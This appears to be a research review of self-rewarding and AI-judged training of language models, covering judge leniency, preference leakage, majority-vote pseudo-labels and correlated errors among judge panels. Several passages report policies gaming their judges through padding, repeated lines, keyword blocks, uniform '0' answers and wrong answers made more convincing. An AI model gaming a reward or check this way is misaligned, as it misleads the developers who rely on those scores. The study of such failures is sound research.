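A judge's preference for length is the easiest one to see compounding. If a judge favours longer answers, training makes answers longer, and the next round selects the longest of those. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found that the responses their judge chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. They subtracted a penalty proportional to length from each score and adjusted it until the average length difference almost disappeared. One round of training on the corrected pairs gave a win rate of 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.3% without the penalty. Both figures are length-controlled, meaning the benchmark adjusts for the advantage longer answers tend to have.

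*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) controls length differently, by choosing the shortest response among those with scores close to the best and rejecting the longest among those with scores close to the worst. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters over four rounds. Self-rewarding training with this correction raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 35.5%.

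The paper's main method raised that to 39.4% by training the judge as well. The model grades the same response several times, then takes on a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares the gradings and decides which is more accurate. DPO trains the model on these comparisons along with the usual pairs of responses.

This created a second loop, one level up. The meta-judge preferred the more generous of two gradings 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to be more generous in turn. When successive versions of it graded responses from the original, untrained model, the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The model behind those responses had not changed, so the whole increase came from the judge. A developer who tracked progress by the current judge's scores would have counted the increase as improvement.

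*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* avoided this error by measuring progress with outside judges from the GPT-4 family. It trained its own judge only in the first two of four rounds. That judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

### Why the gains fade

Some evidence supports each of three explanations for the fading gains: judges favour what training has already reinforced, arbitrary preferences accumulate, and training pairs become too similar.

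Chen and colleagues' judge is a good example of a model that favours what its training has already favoured. After DPO, the policy itself defines a score for any response, called the implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(policy's probability/reference policy's probability)

DICE starts with a model already trained on human preferences and scores its responses by implicit reward, which is high when training has made a response much more likely. In each round, DICE ranks 16 new responses per prompt by this reward and trains on the best and worst, using the previous round's policy as the reference.

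Suppose training on human preferences raised a wrong answer's share from 25% to 50%, tripling its odds relative to the right answer from 1:3 to 1:1. Its implicit reward then exceeds the right answer's by β × log 3, so an ideal next round would triple the odds again, raising the share to 75%, and the round after that would raise it to 90%. The first step reflects human judgements, and every later step repeats it without new information.

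In practice, DICE includes the length penalty and can mix the original human preference pairs into the training data, and both restrain this drift. The implicit reward was also a reasonable judge at the start, agreeing with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same human data. The table gives length-controlled win rates for DICE and for a baseline in which the model grades its own responses in writing, as in Yuan and colleagues' method.

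| Starting model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, written grades | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Zephyr-7B, written grades | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |

All four scored lower in the third round, and Llama-3-8B with written grades ended with a lower score than it started with. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was not used to choose the training pairs, so the decline is more credible than a rise in the training judge's own scores would be. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed, but they did not test this.

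The idea that arbitrary preferences accumulate comes from *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024). When two responses are equally good, DPO still has to treat one as the winner, and the trained model carries that arbitrary choice into its next round of judging. As evidence, the paper compares how successive versions of Llama 3 ranked the same responses. The versions before and after the first self-rewarding round agreed on the order of only 39% of pairs, less than two random rankings would on average.

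The remedy gives the training labels less weight when the two latest versions disagree. If the versions agree on a share C of pairs, it gives weight C to the pairs as labelled and 1 − C to the same pairs with the labels swapped. At C = 0.5, training favours neither response. At C = 0.9, it favours the chosen one, but the swapped pairs give the loss a finite stopping point.

Wang and colleagues used the implicit reward as the judge and measured accuracy on five tests with answer keys. The averages below compare plain self-rewarding training with CREAM and with an external reward model that also used the tasks' correct answers.

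| Starting model | Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | The model itself | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2 | The model itself, with CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2 | External reward model | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama 3 | The model itself | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3 | The model itself, with CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama 3 | External reward model | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

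CREAM prevented the weaker model from collapsing but recovered little of the ten points that outside information could provide. With the stronger model, it did slightly better than the external judge. Because CREAM measures agreement between versions of the judge, it corrects preferences that change from round to round but can miss a blind spot that stays the same. In the worked example above, every version of the judge prefers the same wrong answer, so agreement is perfect and CREAM would leave the error uncorrected.

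Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a policy's best and worst responses to a prompt, which are paired for training, become more alike as training proceeds. In self-rewarding training with Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so the changes almost cancel if the two are nearly the same.

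Their method restores the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. It can take rejected responses from the original model and chosen ones from a temporary model trained one step ahead. It ran for half as many rounds as ordinary self-rewarding, to keep the computation comparable, and reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary self-rewarding.

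Shrinking contrast explains a plateau better than a decline, because a vanishing update leaves the policy unchanged. The declines in the other two studies require training that pushes the policy in the wrong direction. A decline is not inevitable, since ordinary self-rewarding training was still improving on AlpacaEval 2 in its fourth round in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the model's own grades with those of a stronger outside judge, AutoJ-13B, improved both methods, whereas the smaller AutoJ-6B made little overall difference. The judge's quality mattered at least as much as its being the same model as the policy.

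### Gains scored by another language model

Most of the gains reported so far come from benchmarks that a language model scores. If that model is connected to the training data, it may favour the trained policy for reasons unrelated to quality. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, and asked the three large models to compare the students' responses.

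Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of that rate and the one it gets from the other student's teacher:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates

The final score averages this over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the leakage is 20%.

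For Mistral-7B students, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. In a symmetrical contest, a student would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so a shared origin doesn't always produce favouritism. Leakage was also smaller when the judge was a model related to the teacher instead of the teacher itself, at 8.9% for a model from the same series and 2.8% for one from an older series in the same family.

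In the DPO experiment, which bears most directly on RLAIF, the large models only chose the response they preferred from each pair and wrote none of the training text. Leakage fell to 5.2%, or roughly 53% against 47% in a symmetrical contest. One round of training on a judge's preferences therefore gave the policy a modest advantage with that judge. Li and colleagues did not run further rounds, which might increase the advantage.

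The teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy, so the training had left detectable traces. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The leakage score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge is more accurate.

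Leakage of this kind probably explains little of Yuan and colleagues' gains, because their training judge came from the Llama family and their benchmark judge was GPT-4. Training and benchmark scoring are more closely linked in the study of temporal self-rewarding, where GPT-4o helped select the examples that taught the model to grade and also scored the final benchmarks. Since every self-rewarding variant started from the same examples, this overlap should affect comparisons between the variants less than it affects their improvement over outside models.

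### Checks on training with rubrics

More recent systems often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted total of those criteria. This narrows the judge's task, but the policy can still learn to meet the criteria without writing a better response.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the judge's errors from the rubric's. It compares the training judge with a panel of strong judges from several model families, some with the rubric and some without. The judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while the others preferred the original model. Most of the gains came on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. Even a better judge won't penalise padding or irrelevance when applying a rubric that omits them.

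Training can also exploit a weak judge directly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy to write lifelike conversation, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, as the judge. The policy learned to score well by writing at great length, repeating recent lines word for word, asking needless questions, or putting several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks, but the policy found others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger model not used in the training.

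Outside judges are convenient for such checks, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains how to read their scores. It scores the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and checks only whether the two curves separate. The gap at any one time means little, because one judge may be more lenient than the other, but a constant difference in leniency can't make the curves drift apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such drift under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in a judge and reproduced policies that learned to exploit them.

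Human checks are rarer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports one from a system that improves an agent by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model's weights. The developers tuned the judge's instructions until 80% of its verdicts exactly matched human labels on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, 51.9% did. The judge also rewarded certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent open every explanation with a block of them. A judge that passes a human check on a small sample can therefore still be a poor source of training signals on other material.

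### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument that self-rewarding training should work. In the paper, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy assigns to it, rather than a grade the model writes. The responses that are already most likely under the policy therefore get the highest reward.

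When the reference is the previous round's policy, the ideal update raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. At β = 1, the update squares each probability before rescaling. If a policy gives one answer 60% and another 40%, the first rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. The first answer gains probability faster than it would under a fixed judge, because the reward gap between the two answers grows each round.

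The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The set of policies that training can reach includes the ideal one for its objective.
- In every round and on every prompt, the policy gives its likeliest response a probability of at least c.
- The likeliest response always leads the runner-up by a fixed margin, γ, in log-probability.
- β is small, at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round.

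Call a prompt unsettled if, after T rounds, the policy still gives its likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of unsettled prompts is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ measures how undecided the original policy is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the likeliest response, so a policy that gives its likeliest response 1% on every prompt has a κ₀ of 100. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor start. But c also applies to the original policy, so √κ₀ can't exceed 1/√c, and further rounds can at most halve the bracketed expression in the bound.

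More importantly, the theorem's guarantee about the final policy does not depend on correctness. The paper calls the policy's own most likely response "optimal", so a policy that gives a wrong price with 99% confidence satisfies the guarantee just as well as one that gives the right price. Fu and colleagues say explicitly that the early rounds are meant to make the policy internally consistent, not to match any external preference.

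Greater confidence can still raise accuracy. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, sharpening the policy raises the chance that a single sample is right from 40% towards 100%. Sharpening helps overall when the model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample, though it lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong. This analysis doesn't cover Yuan and colleagues' procedure, in which the model reads a response and writes a grade, because a model's written grades can disagree with its own probabilities.

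Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, tested both kinds of signal on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They used only problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, so the task was to rank correct solutions by quality. The model's own comparisons correlated with those of a much stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, at −0.2 on GSM8K and 0.19 on long sums. A measure of the model's confidence in each word, which is closer to Fu and colleagues' reward, correlated with the strong judge at 0.56 on GSM8K.

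These correlations show that a model asked for its opinion can be a worse judge of its solutions than its own probabilities would suggest. They concern only differences between correct solutions, so they don't show that the model mistakes wrong answers for right ones. The effect on later accuracy depended on the training method. DPO on the model's comparisons raised GSM8K test accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3%, while a ranking method without DPO's tie to a reference policy lowered it to 55.4%.

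## How does a model that judges itself lock in its mistakes?

Researchers can measure self-rewarding training more exactly on mathematics problems than on open-ended prompts. Each mathematics problem has a known answer, so they can compare every reward the model gives itself with the reward based on that answer.

A model can grade its own responses in writing, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. It can also reward the final answer it gives most often, or the responses in which it is most confident. The last two methods need no written grade, but the model's existing tendencies still determine what training reinforces.

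### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the unlabelled questions of the test they would take. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer became the label. Responses with that answer earned a reward of 1 and all others 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model's answers determined the next labels.

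Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. A single response from the trained model was more accurate on average than a vote among 64 responses from the original model, so the model had learned more than to repeat its original votes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Part of the improvement may reflect tidier output, since a smaller model's accuracy on the easiest MATH-500 problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

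When training on AIME 2024 began, the vote gave the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When a label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still earns the correct reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". This happened often because the original model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them. The protection weakens as the model becomes more consistent, because more of its wrong responses then match the wrong label.

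### Measuring the errors in a self-assigned reward

Tan and colleagues, in their study of models that reward themselves, define three measures of these errors. Suppose the policy writes G responses to a question. Let r be the reward that training uses for a response, and r* the correct reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reward noise is the average size of the error:

noise = (1/G) × Σ |r − r*|

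Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion. Let s be the reward that a response would earn if only the policy that wrote it did the scoring. Then

coupling = 1 − (1/G) × Σ |r − s|

Skew compares over-reward, the total by which rewards exceed the correct ones, with under-reward, the total by which they fall short. If p is the share of responses that are right,

skew = under-reward/over-reward − p/(1 − p)

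The last term is the ratio that random errors would produce, since under-reward affects only right answers and over-reward affects only wrong ones. A negative skew means that over-reward makes up more of the error than it would if errors were random.

Suppose 10 of 16 attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, 4 are right, and 2 share a third answer. The table compares majority vote with a frequency-based reward, which scores each attempt by the share of attempts that gave the same answer.

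| Answer | Attempts | Correct reward | Majority-vote reward | Frequency-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Right answer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Majority vote gets 14 of the 16 rewards wrong, so its noise is 14/16 = 0.875. The noise of the frequency-based reward is (10 × 0.625 + 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.125)/16, or about 0.59. Both have a coupling of 1, the maximum, because the policy's answers fully determine the reward.

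The frequency-based reward is less noisy than majority vote, but it still pushes the policy towards the common wrong answer and away from the right one, as majority vote does. Tan and colleagues train with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. After this rescaling, the common wrong answer scores +0.77 under majority vote and +0.76 under the frequency-based reward, while the right answer scores −1.29 and −1.07.

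On this one question, majority vote has a skew of 4/10 − 4/12 = +0.07, even though ten of its fourteen errors are over-rewards. The drift towards over-reward appears only across several questions. Suppose all 16 attempts at a second question are right, so majority vote makes no errors there. Now 20 of the 32 attempts are right, and random errors would produce under-reward and over-reward in the ratio 20/12, or 1.67. The actual ratio is still 4/10, so the skew is −1.27. This happens because majority vote makes its errors on questions the policy tends to get wrong, where there are few right answers to under-reward.

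More attempts would not correct the label. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors caused by small samples from errors caused by the policy's real preference for a wrong answer. More sampling reduces only the first kind, so 1,600 attempts in the same proportions would produce the same wrong answer with greater certainty. They conclude that there is generally no way to identify such a wrong preference without outside supervision.

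### Why over-reward does more harm

To find out which reward errors matter most, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems. They added errors of controlled size and kind to correct rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused training to collapse. At the same noise level, over-reward reduced accuracy more than under-reward. Over-reward pushes the policy towards wrong answers, whereas under-reward weakens the push towards right ones. Stronger coupling helped on questions where the majority answer was right and hurt where it was wrong.

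In another experiment they ran ordinary majority-vote training and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

The last two rows exaggerate the contrast. Majority vote produces more over-rewards than under-rewards, so correcting all the over-rewards removes more errors than correcting all the under-rewards. The experiment with constant noise avoids this problem.

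The 16 attempts above help explain the result. Correcting only the over-rewards would give all 16 attempts a reward of 0, so GRPO would have nothing to compare and the question would drop out of training. Correcting only the under-rewards would give a reward of 1 to both the right answer and the common wrong one, so training would still reinforce the mistake. The policy that reached 96.0% thus learned nothing directly from questions where its majority answer was wrong. Skipping those questions was enough, but identifying them required the answer key.

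### When wrong votes cancel out

Wrong labels do less damage if they push the model in unrelated directions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the training update that majority votes would produce with the update from an answer key on the same responses. Each update combines many questions, and at typical batch sizes a question's own responses accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore had little effect unless other wrong labels pushed the model in the same direction.

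The similarity of two updates can be measured on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite directions. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the similarity at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones cut it to 0.29. The similarity was 0.997 for majority vote, 0.982 for a learned reward model and 0.90 for INTUITOR, a reward based on the model's confidence. A reward model or a confidence score can favour the same kind of response on every question, so its errors add up, and the same should hold for any judge with a blind spot.

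Training with an answer key can still improve a model more than training with majority votes, despite the near-perfect figure for majority vote. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single responses rose by 24 points with majority votes and by 26 with the key. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, compared with 84.5% with the key. Majority-vote training mainly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would have voted for.

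Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model makes the same mistake on many questions. That may be why it did so much worse than correct labels in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where the arithmetic problems were very similar and one recurring error could affect thousands of them.

### From sharper answers to collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority-vote rewards compound just as a fixed judge's preferences do. If the majority answer stays the same from round to round, training drives its probability towards 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

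They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence-based reward. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether the answer was correct.

Longer training can cause a different failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. With two of the sets, the model's best results matched those from training with correct labels. With the third, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

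Majority vote rewards agreement, and a policy that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other attempts had ended in 0 too. He and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes that the majority answer doesn't change, and here the policy abandoned its original answers for a single answer to every question.

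He and colleagues compared majority vote with four confidence-based rewards, and with all five, accuracy rose and then fell. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses ever shorter, because each added word lowers that probability. Two rewards that averaged confidence over the words made responses repetitive. Accuracy fell more slowly with majority vote, but even the most stable settings the researchers found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a sharp decline under majority vote in three Qwen models trained on MATH.

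The size of the training set helps explain why these runs collapsed while TTRL's improved. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. TTRL used small test sets, where the model can settle on an answer to each question without adopting a habit that affects them all. In one experiment, nearly all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, yet accuracy on other problems still improved. This is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' analysis, under which a model can improve even when its training labels are wrong.

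Even stable training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on AIME 2024. The share of responses that agreed with the majority rose much faster than it did in training with correct labels, with no matching gain in accuracy. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) explains that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer is the majority answer.

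Repeating the vote during training contributes to collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once from the original model and kept those labels throughout, training became much more stable and accuracy was about as good. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but the policy can't raise its reward by changing them.

### Pooling votes from two policies

Tan and colleagues propose a method called RLER, which weakens the link between a policy and its own reward by training two or more copies of a model. The copies learn from different questions and so grow apart. For each question, the method pools their responses and works in three steps:

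1. It finds the most common answer in the pool and estimates the pool's confidence in that answer, α.
2. It gives each response a reward of (1 − α) × its frequency-based reward + α × its majority-vote reward.
3. It limits how many responses with the majority answer enter training when α is low.

After training, the method merges the copies into a single model, so using the model costs no more than before.

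Suppose the 16 attempts above came from two policies, eight from each, and α was set to 0.625, the common wrong answer's share. That answer would get a reward of 0.86, and the right answer would get 0.09. Training would use only five of the ten responses with the common wrong answer, but all six others. This would reduce the mistake's influence, but training would still reward it. Pooling attempts helps more when the policies disagree, because a mistake that only one of them makes consistently can then lose the vote.

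The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested it on six sets of math problems, some from competitions. The table gives averages over these sets.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of one response | Share with at least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's written verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Frequency-based reward | 27.1% | 31.6% |
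| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Confidence (INTUITOR) | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER recovered most of the difference in average accuracy between majority vote and correct labels. But every form of self-reward, including RLER, left the model able to solve fewer problems in eight attempts than before training (last column), while correct labels slightly increased the number. As the model gave its most likely answers more often, it lost some correct answers that it used to find occasionally.

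The blended reward alone accounted for much of RLER's improvement here, reaching 36.0% with a single policy. Pooling mattered more on the synthetic arithmetic problems, where it raised the accuracy of majority-vote training from 57.4% to 67.6%. The blended reward alone reached 63.2% on those problems. The full method reached 71.5% with four policies, far below the 93.2% reached by training on correct labels.

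The effect of written verdicts also varied. They lowered accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B from 13.5% to 10.9% on another mathematics collection, but raised it from 41.5% to 48.3% on synthetic arithmetic and from 48.7% to 52.8% on a broad test of academic subjects. Majority vote did better in all three cases.

### Training on written self-judgements

Zhou examined written verdicts in more detail, in a small training loop that the paper calls self-play. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and graded them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. The held-out check was an exact match on the final answer for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

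Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In the run that Zhou analysed most closely, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 0.651 to 0.906, and its discrimination fell from 0.313 to 0.059, which made its verdict almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy barely changed. DPO probably had fewer pairs to train on because so few answers were rejected.

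A control run replaced the judge's verdicts with exact-match rewards and kept the algorithm and data the same. The judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. But even correct rewards raised accuracy by only three points in such a short run, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence about what longer self-judging would do.

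One model played both parts, so the pass rate could also have risen because the judge became more lenient, as happened in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Zhou tested this by having the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion one and from 0.60 to 0.89 for a 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the errors had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and they were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors.

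The effect appeared in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. All five runs started from the same model, so chance variation in training seems to have determined whether the policy learned to write the kind of wrong answers the judge accepts. The three runs with inflated pass rates also produced much longer outputs, unlike the Qwen experiment, so a filter that catches wrong answers in one case might miss them in the other.

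Zhou deliberately weakened the policy by requiring a fixed answer format and switching off its usual reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% on school-level problems. The judge also had little room to reason, although the same model solves about 93% of these problems when it works them out properly. When the policy could reason, its accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 0.89, the judge slightly understated accuracy.

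The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In one of the runs with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. The risk is therefore greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are also where developers have the most reason to want further training.

Self-judging can work on hard problems if the answers are easy to check. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution may take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check. When the model's own written verdicts served as the reward, the share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, and then recovered. True accuracy kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than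 80% with either of two grading prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them.

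## Does a second judge or a panel break the loop?

Whether a second judge catches the first one's mistakes depends on how often the two make the same ones. In the earlier example with 16 candidates and normally distributed errors, the winner's average score was 2.50, but its average true quality was only 1.25. A second judge with independent errors would, on average, score it correctly. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second judge will on average share 60% of the first one's error of 1.25 and give a score of 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 2.00. This is lower than the first judge's score, so it could be mistaken for a successful correction, but it is still 0.75 too high.

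A panel can also choose the output. In the table, several such judges score the same 16 candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest average score.

| Judges on the panel | True quality, independent errors | Overstatement, independent errors | True quality, correlation 0.6 | Overstatement, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
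| 10 | 1.68 | 0.17 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Very many | 1.77 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.84 |

If the judges' errors are independent, they cancel, so a large enough panel would find the best candidate and score it accurately. With a correlation of 0.6 between the judges' errors, even an unlimited number of judges would remove only a third of the overstatement.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

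effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ. It measures how much averaging reduces the judges' errors, but does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Three studies applied the formula to real panels of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used models to decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used them to pick the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used them to check labels for online shopping data.

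| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier models in the last row come from competing companies and were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 349 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided,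 even when they had different developers and designs. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judge.

Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel's majority vote beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. Better methods of combining the votes, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. The answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed widely, so some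 of the judges' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

Panels can still be worthwhile. The one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on general questions (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%).

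### Judges that favour familiar writing

Using a judge from another model family reduces one error, self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) compared older models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The 52-point difference probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, and a judge unsure about a close case could reasonably lean towards the model that usually writes the better response.

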